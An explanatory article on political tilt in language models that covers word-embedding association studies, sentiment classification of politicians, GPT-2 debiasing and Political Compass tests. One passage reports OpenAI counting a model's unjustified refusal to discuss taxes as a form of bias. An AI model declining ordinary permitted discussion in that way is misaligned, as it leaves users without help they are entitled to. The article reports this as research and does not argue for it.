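# Left-Leaning Outputs in Language Models, from Word Embeddings to Chat Models

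## What a political tilt in a language model means

A political tilt in a language model is a systematic difference in how the model treats left-wing and right-wing positions, or in how readily it agrees with them. The term does not imply intent or fault. A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large collection of text to predict what comes next in a passage. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Since 2019, researchers have reported political tilts in these models and in the simpler programs that came before them, and most of the reports describe a tilt to the left.

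The reports are hard to combine because researchers have used the phrase "political bias" for at least four different measurements. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, complained that the field had no clear definition of it. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, objected to the phrase itself. In statistics, bias is distance from the true value, and without a good definition of political neutrality, there is no true value to measure from. They use "ideology" instead, meaning only the pattern of positions that a model expresses when asked. Verbs such as "agree" and "lean", when applied to a model, should likewise describe only its output and leave open whether it believes anything.

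### Embeddings, base models and chat models

A word embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents one word in a program that handles text. The program learns these numbers from the words that appear nearby. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) quotes the linguists' slogan for this idea: "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". Words that appear in similar surroundings get similar lists, so "tax" is close to "levy" and far from "trombone". Older embeddings give each word one fixed list, so "rich" has the same numbers in "tax the rich" and "rich soil". Newer language models also start from embeddings, but they adjust the numbers to fit the surrounding words.

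A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. At each point in a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. After training on trillions of tokens, the model imitates text in general very well, but it is a poor assistant. Given "Should the rich pay more tax?", it may well continue with four more exam questions or a quarrel from a comment thread, because text like that often follows such a question on the web.

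A chat model is a base model trained further to answer users helpfully and acceptably. The standard recipe comes from OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how the company turned the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate these instruction examples. The contractors then ranked several of the model's own answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained the model further to produce the kind of answer that ranked high. This last stage, called preference training, usually relies on a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers the raters would prefer.

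Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this captures "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", by which they meant mostly the contractors and the researchers. All of this later training also takes little computation. Based on the figures in Türkoğlu's *Large Language Models* (2026), the instruction and preference stages for the largest InstructGPT model together needed less than 2% of the computation used for GPT-3's text prediction. Those figures leave out payments to the people who wrote and ranked responses.

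In 2026, developers still train models in the same order, with text prediction first, then instruction examples, then preference training. *Ministral 3* (2026), the French company Mistral's account of a family of small models, describes a stage of instruction examples and then a preference stage, in which the model writes two candidate answers to each prompt and a reward model ranks them. Some developers have added a final stage. The training of the open models OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) analyzes, ends with rewards for answers that a program can check, as in mathematics. Language models now sometimes do the rating instead of people. GPT-4.1, for example, judged 125,000 of OLMo 3's preference pairs.

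A tilt could come from the web text, the people who write the examples, or the raters. So it matters a good deal whether a study tested a base model or a chat model, even when the two have nearly the same name.

### Four measurements under one name

Taxing the rich is a convenient test case because it is an ordinary left-right question and all four measurements apply to it.

With an embedding, a researcher can compute whether "tax" lies nearer to "fairness" or to "theft", or whether the names of politicians who favour a higher top tax rate lie nearer to pleasant or to unpleasant words. The result is a distance between words, not a claim about what the top rate should be. It is easy to misread because a newspaper column that mocks the slogan "taxation is theft" puts "taxation" and "theft" side by side, just as a column that defends the slogan does.

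One way to measure a model's political tilt is to test whether it agrees with political statements. The best-known source of such statements is the Political Compass, an online questionnaire. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) reproduces its 62 statements. Number 18 in that list is "The rich are too highly taxed", and the permitted answers run from strong disagreement to strong agreement. A questionnaire like this, which turns agreement into a position on political axes, is called an orientation test. Researchers often give it to a model as a forced choice, meaning that the prompt requires the model to pick one of the listed options. Picking "disagree" for statement 18 moves the model's score to the left. But someone who thinks present tax rates are about right would also disagree, so the answer does not show whether the model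 would raise taxes on anybody.

*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) objects to forced-choice tests because users rarely forbid a chatbot to explain itself. An open-ended test instead judges text that the model writes freely. One of the paper's methods compares a model's wording with that of Republican and Democratic members of Congress. For example, "death tax" would count as Republican wording and "estate tax" as Democratic, although both terms name the same tax.

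OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five forms that slanted prose can take. Suppose a user asks why billionaires get away with paying no tax. The model might present a higher top tax rate as its own opinion. It might give four arguments for the higher rate and one against, or match the user's anger and intensify it. If a different user calls income tax confiscation, the model might put the word in scare quotes, dismissing the user's view. Or it might decline to discuss taxes, which OpenAI also counts as bias when the model has no good reason to refuse. Only some of these faults involve taking a position, and an orientation test would miss most of them.

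The slant that readers perceive is also a separate matter, because it depends on who is reading. Stray (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, calls an answer on a controversial issue neutral if it wins as much approval as possible from groups with opposing views and keeps that approval balanced between them. He then recruited 7,434 people, who made 208,152 evaluations of AI responses. This definition relies on what the opposing groups approve of, so nobody has to decide in advance what counts as left-wing content. An answer about taxing the rich could give both sides equal space and still lose one side's approval by calling a deduction a "loophole".

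These measurements could give conflicting results for a single model. A model that learned from many business pages, where "tax" often appears near "burden" and "drag", might have word associations that lean right. When forced to choose, the same model might disagree that the rich are too highly taxed, which is a left-leaning answer. When a user asks for a briefing on top tax rates, it might give equal space to the arguments from revenue and inequality and the arguments from incentives and capital flight, and voters of both parties might approve of the result. Another model might answer every questionnaire item by saying it has no political opinions. It would show no lean on the orientation test, but when users ask for a plan to close a budget gap, it might include a higher top rate nine times out of ten.

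For this reason, a left-leaning result from embeddings does not confirm one from questionnaires. Both results might have a common cause, such as the same web text, but that requires evidence.

### Two axes

"Left" also covers at least two kinds of opinion, economic and social. The left end of the economic axis represents support for redistribution and public or collective control of the economy, and the right end represents support for markets and private competition. The social axis runs from personal freedom to authority and tradition. Taxing the rich is an economic issue, for example, while the legality of abortion is a social one.

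The Political Compass, which dates from 2001, exists because its makers thought a single line inadequate. Their example is France's National Front. People call it far right, they point out, yet its economic policies have sometimes stood to the left of the French Socialists', and its extremism lies in its social attitudes. Left and right, on their account, are "essentially a measure of economics", and everything else needs a scale of its own. The test adds up weighted answers into two scores, each between −10 and 10, and the two scores put the person or the model into one of four quadrants. The quadrant that matters most in the literature on language models is the left-libertarian one: economically left and socially liberal. ("Libertarian" here refers to personal freedom only. In American politics the word usually implies free markets as well, which would put a libertarian in a different quadrant.)

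Faulborn and colleagues also separate an economic dimension from a cultural one, citing political scientists who find that two dimensions describe the American public better than one. An unqualified report that a model "leans left" may therefore rest on either dimension or both. A model could be liberal on abortion and drugs but take no distinctive position on taxes.

### The choice of yardstick

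A position is left or right only by comparison with something, and studies have compared models with quite different things.

The simplest yardstick is the midpoint of the questionnaire. Faulborn and colleagues give a clear formula for one. For the left-wing statements, take the share of a model's valid answers that agree and subtract the share that disagree; call the result $B_{\text{left}}$. Do the same for the right-wing statements to get $B_{\text{right}}$. Then

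$$\text{tilt} = \frac{B_{\text{right}} - B_{\text{left}}}{2}$$

which runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). A model that agrees with 60% of left statements and disagrees with 20% has a $B_{\text{left}}$ of 0.4. If it agrees with 30% of right statements and disagrees with 50%, its $B_{\text{right}}$ is −0.2, and its tilt is −0.3. A model that says yes to everything scores zero. That is deliberate, because on their definition a model that argues for both sides has no ideology to report.

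The weakness is that the zero point depends on the choice of statements. The Political Compass also includes "Governments should penalise businesses that mislead the public", which few conservatives would reject. If a questionnaire counted agreement with such statements as left-wing, and had nothing equally mild on the other side, the average voter would score left of centre. The makers of the Political Compass present it as applicable to all democracies and reject calls to narrow the scale to fit the politics of the day. But Faulborn and colleagues say there is little documentation of how the statements were developed or who took part in any trials, and they do not regard the test as a scientific instrument. Without such records, we can't tell which population, if any, would average zero.

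The average American's position is a different zero point from the midpoint of a questionnaire. In a survey by Pew Research Center (2025), 58% of Americans wanted higher tax rates on household income above $400,000, 21% wanted no change and 19% wanted lower rates. Among Democrats and those who lean Democratic, 74% wanted an increase. Among Republicans and those who lean Republican, 43% wanted an increase and about three in ten wanted a cut. So a model that disagrees with "The rich are too highly taxed" is left of the questionnaire's midpoint but, on this issue, roughly where most of the country is. Most Republicans would probably disagree with the statement too, though Pew's question was worded differently. Aldahoul and colleagues gave models 46 questions from a large election survey, along with bills that Congress had voted on and cases that the Supreme Court had decided, so that they could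 compare the models' answers with those of voters, legislators and justices.

Studies outside the United States usually compare a model's answers with the positions of a country's parties. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) had language models fill in the Wahl-O-Mat, a website that shows German voters how closely their answers match each party's positions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) used the Swiss equivalent, Smartvote, where 184 elected members of parliament from six parties had answered the same questions. These parties provide a finer scale than the two American ones, but the scale is specific to each country. Support for an annual wealth tax matches existing policy in Switzerland, where every canton already levies one, but would match the left wing of the Democratic Party in the United States.

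None of these yardsticks is the correct one. Changing which point counts as neutral doesn't change the order of two models that answer the same questions, so a finding that one model is to the left of another depends less on the choice of yardstick than a finding that a model is simply "left".

### The systems, in order

The kind of system available in a given year largely decided which measurement researchers could make.

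- **2013 to 2019, word embeddings.** At Google, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, introduced the method known as word2vec, which learned its lists of numbers from 1.6 billion words in less than a day. An embedding produces no sentences, so word associations are all there is to measure.
- **2018 to 2019, BERT and GPT-2.** Google's BERT fills in missing words, and OpenAI's GPT-2 continues a passage. Neither had training to answer questions, and researchers had to infer agreement from a filled blank or a continuation.
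- **2020, GPT-3.** OpenAI's next model was over a hundred times the size of GPT-2 and could pick up a task from instructions or a few examples in the prompt. It was still a base model.
- **Late 2022, ChatGPT.** With a preference-trained chat model open to the public, anyone could paste in a questionnaire and get answers, and many researchers did.
- **2026.** Current models, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, can answer a questionnaire, write a policy paper and supply text for human raters to judge. For the closed ones, though, outsiders rarely get the base version, and without it they cannot compare a model before and after preference training.

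## Word vectors that placed conservatives nearer to negative words

David Rozado, a researcher at Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand who later wrote *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, looked for political tilt in seven word embeddings that anyone could download and build into other software. Rozado (2020) reported in *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models* that all seven placed negative words nearer to conservatives and positive words nearer to liberals. The political meaning of this result is less clear and depends on how he measured the associations.

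### Building an axis

The list of numbers that stands for a word is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow from a fixed origin. Rozado scales every arrow to length one, so that only its direction matters. He then adds up the arrows for a handful of related words, such as "conservative", "conservatives" and "right-winger", and scales the sum back to length one. This gives an average direction for the group, which he calls a pole. He builds another pole from "liberal", "progressive", "left-winger" and the like. Subtracting the conservative pole $C$ from the liberal pole $L$ gives an arrow that points from one to the other, and this arrow, scaled to length one again, is the axis:

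$$\mathbf{a}=\frac{L-C}{\lVert L-C\rVert}$$

The subtraction largely cancels what the two poles have in common, such as their tendency to appear near "election" and "senator". To place any other word $w$ on the axis, Rozado multiplies each number in the word's vector by the matching number in the axis and adds the products. The result, written $w\cdot\mathbf{a}$, is the word's projection. It lies between −1 and 1 and is positive when the word leans towards the liberal pole.

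Rozado's embeddings use 200 or 300 numbers per word, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let "liberal" be (0.96, 0.28) and "liberals" (0.96, −0.28). Their sum is (1.92, 0), which scales to (1, 0). Let "conservative" be (0.28, 0.96) and "conservatives" (−0.28, 0.96), which give (0, 1) in the same way. The difference between the poles is (1, −1), so the axis is (0.71, −0.71). Projecting a word then means subtracting its second number from its first and multiplying by 0.71. Here are four more invented vectors, with the label that a list of positive and negative words might give each one:

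| Word | Vector | Label | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| generous | (0.92, 0.38) | +1 | 0.38 |
| honest | (0.60, 0.80) | +1 | −0.14 |
| corrupt | (0.80, 0.60) | −1 | 0.14 |
| cruel | (0.38, 0.92) | −1 | −0.38 |

The last step is to correlate the labels with the projections. The coefficient here is 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the positive words tend to lie nearer the liberal end, although "honest" and "corrupt" go against the pattern. Real results look much the same, with a general tendency across thousands of words and many exceptions.

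The older and better-known measure is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published in 2017. They took its pleasant and unpleasant words from the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test for people. WEAT builds no axis. It starts from the cosine between two words, which for arrows of length one is the same sum of products as before. For each political word $w$, it takes the average cosine with the pleasant words $A$ and subtracts the average cosine with the unpleasant words $B$:

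$$s(w)=\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

WEAT then compares the average $s$ of the liberal words with the average $s$ of the conservative words, and divides the gap by the spread of $s$ over both groups. In the toy example, "liberal" scores 0.12 and "conservative" −0.12, so the two methods agree. They usually will, because both use the same cosines. In practice, they differ more in their word lists, since WEAT's has only 50 words, half pleasant and half unpleasant. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, tried a range of measures, including WEAT, on six commonly used sets of embeddings and concluded that no single measure fully captures bias.

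### Seven embeddings and 3,623 words

The seven embeddings came from three methods (word2vec, GloVe and FastText) and from text that included Google News, Wikipedia, Twitter and Common Crawl, a very large archive of web pages. Rozado took 3,623 words labelled positive or negative from the Harvard General Inquirer, a word list that researchers have long used to analyse texts. When a word had several senses, he used the label of the most common one, so "fun" counted as positive despite its negative sense in "making fun of".

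He checked the method on contrasts that hardly anyone disputes. In the Google News embedding, he built axes from death to life, from disease to health, from dictatorship to democracy, and from malevolent to respected historical figures. On all four, the Harvard words tended to fall on the expected sides. Such axes can also reflect facts. Countries' positions on an axis from poor to rich follow their GDP, and car brands' positions on a price axis follow what the cars cost. Professions' positions on a political axis match the party their members donate to, though only mildly. The method does not find a slant everywhere. On an axis made from popular male and female first names, five of the seven embeddings were close to neutral.

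Rozado then built six political axes. An earlier draft of the study, *Algorithmic Bias and the Biases of the Bias Catchers* (Rozado, 2019), lists the correlations in its appendix. A positive correlation means that positive words lie towards the liberal pole.

| Axis | Conservative pole (examples) | Liberal pole (examples) | Harvard words, average | Lowest and highest embedding | All 17 lexicons, weighted average |
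|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal ideology | conservative, right-winger | liberal, progressive | 0.30 | 0.17 to 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Party | Republican, GOP | Democrat, Democratic Party | 0.15 | 0.03 to 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Presidential candidates since 2000 | Trump, Romney | Clinton, Obama | 0.19 | 0.02 to 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Abstract ideologies | conservatism, illiberalism | liberalism, egalitarianism | 0.20 | −0.09 to 0.40 | 0.17 |
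| Extreme ideologies | far right, fascism, Nazis | far left, communism, socialists | 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Public figures | Cheney, Limbaugh | Pelosi, Winfrey | 0.22 | 0.12 to 0.31 | 0.23 |

These correlations are modest. If the projections of the positive words and of the negative words form bell curves of equal width, a correlation of 0.30 means that a random positive word lies closer to the liberal pole than a random negative word about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance. At 0.15, this happens about 58% of the time. The correlation is higher for the axis from ugly to beautiful (0.62) and the axis from poor to rich (0.47). But the political result is not small compared with the correlation between negative words and first names common among African Americans, which is only 0.14 and which earlier researchers had treated as a serious fault in embeddings.

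The table also qualifies the statement that all seven embeddings lean the same way. On the axis of abstract ideologies, two of them came out very slightly in the other direction, at −0.04 and −0.09. On the other five axes every embedding has the expected sign, though the weakest values are hardly above zero. (The published version uses rank correlations, which Rozado found to give similar outcomes.)

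To check that the result did not depend on the Harvard list, Rozado repeated the work with 16 other lexicons, including WEAT's 50 words. Results from different lexicons correlated at 0.84 on average, and results from different embeddings at 0.77. He took the second figure as a sign that the embeddings had captured the same associations independently. That overstates their independence, because three of the seven embeddings come from Common Crawl and two more from mixtures built around Wikipedia, which makes closer to four bodies of text than seven. The lexicons overlap too, since seven of the 17 belong to the Harvard General Inquirer, including a list of virtues and vices whose description refers to "the perspective of middle-class society". Both averages also cover all of his axes, including looks and money, on which agreement is easy to get.

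The extra lexicons show the weakness of a short word list. For the presidential candidates, the correlation was 0.04 with WEAT's 50 words and 0.19 with the Harvard words. For personal ideology, it was 0.38 with WEAT's words and 0.30 with the Harvard words.

Rozado also tested whether a few odd words in the poles accounted for the correlations. He deleted a random quarter of the words, rebuilt the axis, and measured again, repeating this 500 times. He then did the same with half and with three quarters of the words deleted. Deleting a quarter made almost no difference. Deleting half or three quarters often shrank the correlations but rarely reversed them.

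On April 26, 2019, he searched four databases for papers on bias in word embeddings and found 28. Of these, 26 discussed gender, 15 discussed race or ethnicity, and none discussed political bias. In the 2019 draft, which counted 29 papers, he attributed this partly to the politics of universities, where Democrats far outnumber Republicans in most departments, and wrote of an "orthodox epistemic community". In the published version, which is milder, he suggested blind spots and a lack of technical vocabulary. The count can't show why the papers left out political bias. By the time he published, others had begun to study it, and his references include a 2019 conference paper by Knoche, Popović and colleagues, *Identifying Biases in Politically Biased Wikis Through Word Embeddings*.

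### What the association could mean

Rozado's results on gender show the risk of reading opinions into word vectors. "Engineer" and "programmer" lie closer to the masculine pole in most embeddings, as many researchers had reported, but so do "janitor", "beggar" and "murderer". The position of "murderer" can be explained without hostility to men, because most murderers are men and news reports reflect that. A negative word can end up near a group because writers dislike the group, because they are describing something true, or because a subject often brings the two together, and the projection is the same in each case.

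In politics, subject matter could well contribute to these associations. Lists of negative words normally include "crime", "war" and "attack", which are also political issues. If a party talks more than its rival about crime and terrorism, or holds the presidency during a war, its name will be closer to those words even in vectors trained on neutral reports.

Other senses of the words may also affect the results. The single vector for "conservative" combines its political sense with the one in "conservative estimate", and the vector for "liberal" combines its political sense with the one in "liberal helping". Surnames can also be ordinary words. "Gore" might move the pole for Democratic candidates towards negative words, and "Frank" might move the pole for liberal public figures towards positive ones. Party names have fewer everyday senses, and the party axis gives the weakest average, 0.15,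 which is half the figure for personal ideology. That fits the idea that unrelated senses inflate the larger number. But the party result is positive in every embedding, so unrelated senses are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

Some of the poles also look unbalanced. The extreme-right pole contains "nazi", "nazis" and "nazism", while the extreme-left pole contains "socialism" and "socialists", words that many European voters use to describe themselves. We should expect negative words to lie closer to the Nazi terms. On the axis of abstract ideologies, "illiberalism", which is mostly a term of criticism, is set against "egalitarianism", which mostly isn't. Deleting words at random can't fix this, since a random half of an unbalanced list tends to be unbalanced too. The axes made of party names and presidential candidates are fairer comparisons, so conclusions should rest on those.

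An axis also shows only relative position. A correlation of 0.19 for presidential candidates could mean that the Republicans are close to negative words, that the Democrats are close to positive words, or that both are close to negative words and the Republicans are slightly closer.

Rozado himself had doubts about calling any of this bias. He noted in the draft that machine-learning researchers had moved away from the statistical meaning of the word and begun to use it for a departure from a *desirable* outcome, whatever the true rates were. An embedding that puts "nursing" near "woman" matches the labour market, so it is biased only in the newer sense. The older sense hardly applies to conservatives, for the reason Aldahoul and colleagues later gave about language models. Rozado used the word because earlier researchers had used it for race and gender on the same kind of evidence, and he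 argued that if those associations count as bias, so does this one. That is a fair argument for using the label consistently, but it doesn't settle whether the label suits any of these associations. In the published paper, he doubted that one word should cover associations with such different and often unclear causes.

### Embeddings trained on one side's news

One way to find out where the association comes from is to compare embeddings trained on different texts. In *Using word embeddings to probe sentiment associations of politically loaded terms*, Rozado and al-Gharbi (2021) trained a separate embedding for each of 47 American news outlets, using 27 million news and opinion articles published between 1975 and 2019. Their poles were better matched than those of the earlier study. One axis contrasted all the Republican senators of March 2020 with all the Democratic ones, another used every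 president since the Second World War, and a third used 35 influential journalists from each side.

Left-leaning outlets associated positive words with liberals and Democrats and negative words with conservatives and Republicans, while right-leaning outlets did the reverse. These associations had a correlation above 0.7 with human ratings of each outlet's slant from the organization AllSides.

Embeddings trained on right-leaning outlets showed the opposite association, which answers several of the doubts about the 2020 result. If the whole effect had come from the use of "liberal" to mean "generous", or from the politics of whoever labelled the lexicons, it should have appeared in those embeddings too. A constant bias in one direction remains possible, too weak to overcome the slant of a partisan outlet but strong enough to matter elsewhere. The results from centrist outlets are consistent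 with this. Their associations resembled those of the left-leaning outlets but were milder, which could mean that centrist journalists favour liberals a little, or that the measurement's zero point is slightly off.

Other researchers have also made use of the fact that word vectors depend on the text they are trained on. Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Biased Terms in News Articles*, trained one embedding on left-wing outlets and one on right-wing outlets, then compared the contexts of words in the two to pick out slanted language. Spliethöver, Keiff and Wachsmuth (2022), in *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect*, did something similar with over 500,000 American news articles to test how accurately embeddings represent the social stereotypes in the press, and concluded that no model does so perfectly. Feng and colleagues later found that extra training on partisan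 text also shifts BERT-type models.

The general-purpose embeddings probably lean as they do because their training text does, though it is unclear which part of the text is responsible. When Rozado and al-Gharbi weighted each outlet by its readership, they found hints that the associations of left-of-centre outlets reach more people, and an embedding trained on Google News could easily have absorbed them. But only some of the seven embeddings were trained largely on news. Three were trained on Common Crawl and one on tweets, and these four also lean the same way on most of the axes. None of these studies removed one kind of source from a general corpus and retrained, which would separate the influence of the press from that of everyday usage. The date of the text should matter too, since Rozado and al-Gharbi found signs that the associations were growing more polarized over time in both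 left- and right-leaning outlets.

### Chat-era models and sentences about politicians

The closest later measurement of the same quantity uses only the models' answers. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) asked language models whether a sentence about a politician was positive, negative or neutral towards that person, then changed the name and asked again. One of their examples is "X has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict", where the right answer should not depend on who X is.

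The researchers took 450 sentences from European news, 150 of each sentiment, choosing only those that would still be grammatical and make factual sense with a different name. This ruled out sentences about "US President Donald Trump", for example. They inserted the names of 1,319 politicians from many countries, whose parties ranged from the far left to the far right, and tested seven models in six languages. The models were Mistral-7B, two sizes each of Qwen and Llama 3, Aya-Expanse-32B and GPT-4o-mini, all much less capable than the models of late 2026. Each model judged 593,550 combinations of name and sentence in each language, for a total of nearly 25 million judgments across all models and languages.

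To measure how much the names mattered, the researchers defined an inconsistency score:

$$IC=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}H(Y_i)$$

Here $m$ is the number of sentences, $Y_i$ is the collection of labels that sentence $i$ receives across all the names, and $H$ is its entropy, a standard measure of how mixed the labels are. If a model labels a sentence positive for every politician, the entropy is zero. If it labels the sentence positive for 80% of them and neutral for the rest, the entropy is 0.72 bits. No combination of model and language scored zero. The score doesn't show which political group a model favors, and it would also rise if a model gave women more positive labels than men. To find the political direction, the researchers averaged the sentiment that each political group received.

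The models judged politicians of the left, centre-left and centre more favourably than average, and those of the right and far right less favourably. The pattern was stronger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese, and stronger in the larger models, which were better at the task overall. In Arabic, for example, the small Llama 3 showed no significant penalty for far-right politicians, while the large one did. Aya, a model trained specifically for many languages, had unusually strong tilts in non-Western languages. Elbouanani and colleagues suspect that this comes from training it on text translated from English and other languages with plentiful data.

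Replacing the real politicians' names with invented ones, matched for gender, birth year and country, reduced the inconsistency and slightly raised accuracy in most cases. A good part of the variation therefore came from what the models had learned about particular people. Some inconsistency remained even with the invented names, and that part is hard to attribute to politics.

Like Rozado, Elbouanani and colleagues found that names from the right attract more negative sentiment than names from the left, and in both studies the difference appears in systems from several makers. The later study also found that centrists do well across all its languages and models, which Rozado's axes could not have shown because they have two ends and no middle. Sentiment in the later study does not rise steadily toward the left. The far left is not among the favoured groups, and the larger Qwen and Llama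 models were more favourable to the centre-right than the smaller ones. Much of the effect may therefore be a penalty for the right and far right, whose politicians presumably get more negative coverage in much of the press, rather than a general preference for the left. When the researchers placed the politicians on two axes instead of one, the left-libertarian ones fared best and the right-authoritarian ones worst.

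The later design also has an advantage that no embedding study could have. Human readers supplied a correct answer for each sentence, so researchers don't need to decide where the political centre lies or how favourably a fair system would regard conservatives. If a model classifies the same words as critical of one politician but neutral towards another, it is wrong about at least one of them. This error matters in practice if, say, a media-monitoring firm uses the model to count hostile articles.

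Elbouanani and colleagues suggest that the training data may be the cause, as it probably was for the embeddings. Their experiment cannot confirm this, because they did not compare any model before and after instruction and preference training.

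## Political leanings of GPT-2, BERT and GPT-3

For several years between word embeddings and ChatGPT, language models could finish a sentence but had little or no training in answering questions. Word associations had mostly favoured liberals, but the evidence on these later models is more mixed. A prominent study of GPT-2 measured no political direction, and several tests of GPT-3 put it closer to conservatives than to liberals. The results depend heavily on how the researchers turned a model's text into a score.

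### GPT-2's continuations

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021) studied a medium-sized GPT-2 in *Mitigating Political Bias in Language Models Through Reinforced Calibration*. According to *Diagnosing and Debiasing Corpus-Based Political Bias and Insults in GPT2* (Kumar, Ma and Zeligson, 2023), the model was trained on WebText, about 40 gigabytes of text from pages that Reddit users had linked to, excluding Wikipedia.

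Liu and colleagues gave GPT-2 openings to finish. They wrote ten with a gap for a first name, ten with a gap for an American state and ten with a gap for a topic. "About voting, people from Texas will" is one, and "I want to talk about abortion, because" is another. In each set of ten, four openings mention no party, three mention Democrats or Hillary Clinton, and three mention Republicans or Donald Trump. The researchers sorted the names by gender, the topics into seven areas, and the states into four groups from blue to red by their 2016 vote. (The red group oddly includes New Jersey, which Clinton won easily.)

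The researchers then used another language model, XLNet, to score each continuation from 0 (liberal) to 1 (conservative). They had trained it further to tell liberal from conservative news, using about 120,000 articles from ten outlets such as CNN, Fox News and Breitbart. It correctly classified nearly all the articles held back for testing. But those came from the same ten outlets, so some of its accuracy may come from recognizing each outlet's house style, which would be little help in scoring text generated by GPT-2.

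From these scores the researchers computed two measures. Let $o$ be one group, such as immigration, and $A$ the whole category, here all topics. $X_o$ is the set of texts about immigration and $X_A$ the set of texts about every topic. Indirect bias uses only the openings that mention no party, and is the distance between the two sets of classifier scores:

$$B_{\text{indirect}}(o,A)=\Delta(X_o,X_A)$$

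The distance $\Delta$ is roughly how far one would have to move the scores in the first set to give them the same distribution as the second. Direct bias repeats the calculation with the Democratic openings ($L$) and again with the Republican ones ($C$), and takes the difference:

$$B_{\text{direct}}=\left|B^{L}_{\text{indirect}}-B^{C}_{\text{indirect}}\right|$$

Immigration had the highest score on both measures. The table also shows how two versions of a correction method affected the indirect scores.

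| Topic area | Direct bias | Indirect bias | Indirect, word-list correction | Indirect, classifier correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 3.58 | 4.27 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Foreign policy | 2.50 | 2.68 | 1.24 | 0.44 |
| Domestic policy | 0.43 | 2.27 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Economics | 2.01 | 2.21 | 1.25 | 0.36 |
| Social issues | 0.38 | 0.84 | 1.16 | 0.58 |
| Elections | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.30 |
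| Healthcare | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.34 |

Two numbers between 0 and 1 can't be more than 1 apart, so these figures must have been rescaled, and only comparisons between them mean much. They also compare each topic with the other topics, never with a neutral point. If GPT-2 wrote equally left-wing text about everything, every topic would match the pool and every indirect score would be zero. If all the other topics scored 0.5, immigration texts scoring 0.9 would give the same result as immigration texts scoring 0.1. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that indirect bias gives the extent of a bias but not its direction. Direct bias doesn't show direction either, since a model that wrote the same left-wing text after both party labels would score zero.

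The 4.27 therefore means that a classifier of news outlets rated GPT-2's texts about immigration as unusual, possibly as unusually conservative. Immigration had only three key phrases ("border wall", "immigration ban" and "sanctuary cities"). If Fox News and Breitbart used these more than the other outlets did, the classifier could have rated texts as slanted just because they were about immigration.

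The study's four sample outputs sound liberal, which is probably why people think it found a left tilt. They were chosen to illustrate the problem, from about 14,000 texts generated by the uncorrected model. In one, GPT-2's continuation of an opening about marijuana is that it should be legal. In another, the opening introduces Amy, a Republican, and in the continuation she votes for Hillary. A third describes an anti-Trump gathering, but a good text predictor should produce that because the opening had already mentioned "fellow democrats".

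The method corrects GPT-2's output during generation, without retraining the model. One version favours words that lie equally far from 250 typically liberal and 250 typically conservative words. The other uses a second news classifier and favours continuations that it rates as about equally likely to be liberal or conservative. The classifier version cut indirect bias from 1.31 to 0.34, averaged over names, states and topics, while the word-list version made the scores for social issues and elections worse. Human readers noticed less of a change. When 170 people rated texts from 1 (extremely unbiased) to 7 (extremely biased), the original GPT-2 averaged 4.72, the classifier version 4.25 and the word-list version 4.15. The classifier used for correction and the one used to measure bias were trained on the same news articles, so part of the large drop in measured bias may come from that overlap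 rather than from less biased text.

Kumar and colleagues also measured political bias in GPT-2 without distinguishing left from right. They defined it as language that suggests a one-sided view of an issue. Their method makes the model lower the probability of words that would make its text more biased. This reduced the average score for political bias by 21%, compared with about 50% for toxicity, threats and other kinds of abuse. Their explanation is that a model can easily avoid a swear word, but leaving "Trump" out of a text can still leave it just as one-sided.

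### The Political Compass as a fill-in-the-blank test

Feng and colleagues measured the direction of models' political leanings by putting the 62 Political Compass statements to 14 models, counting different sizes of the same model as one. Most belonged to the BERT and GPT families, and the set also included ChatGPT and GPT-4.

For BERT-type models, the researchers put each statement into a template with a blank: "Please respond to the following statement: [statement] I ___ with this statement." They took the model's ten most probable words for the blank and separately added up the probabilities of those on a positive list (forms of words such as "agree", "support" and "endorse") and those on a negative list (such as "disagree", "oppose" and "reject"). They classified the answer as agreement or disagreement according to which total was larger, and as strong if the rescaled totals differed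 by more than 0.3.

Statement 18, "The rich are too highly taxed", can illustrate the scoring with invented probabilities. Suppose the model gives "agree" 0.40, "agreed" 0.05 and "believe" 0.03, which total 0.48 for the positive list. It gives "disagree" 0.29 and "disagreed" 0.03, which total 0.32 for the negative list. The other five words are on neither list. Rescaled to add up to one, the totals are 0.60 and 0.40. The difference is 0.20, so the answer is "agree", which moves the model to the right on the economic axis. If "disagree" had only 0.13, the rescaled totals would be 0.75 and 0.25, and the answer would be "strongly agree".

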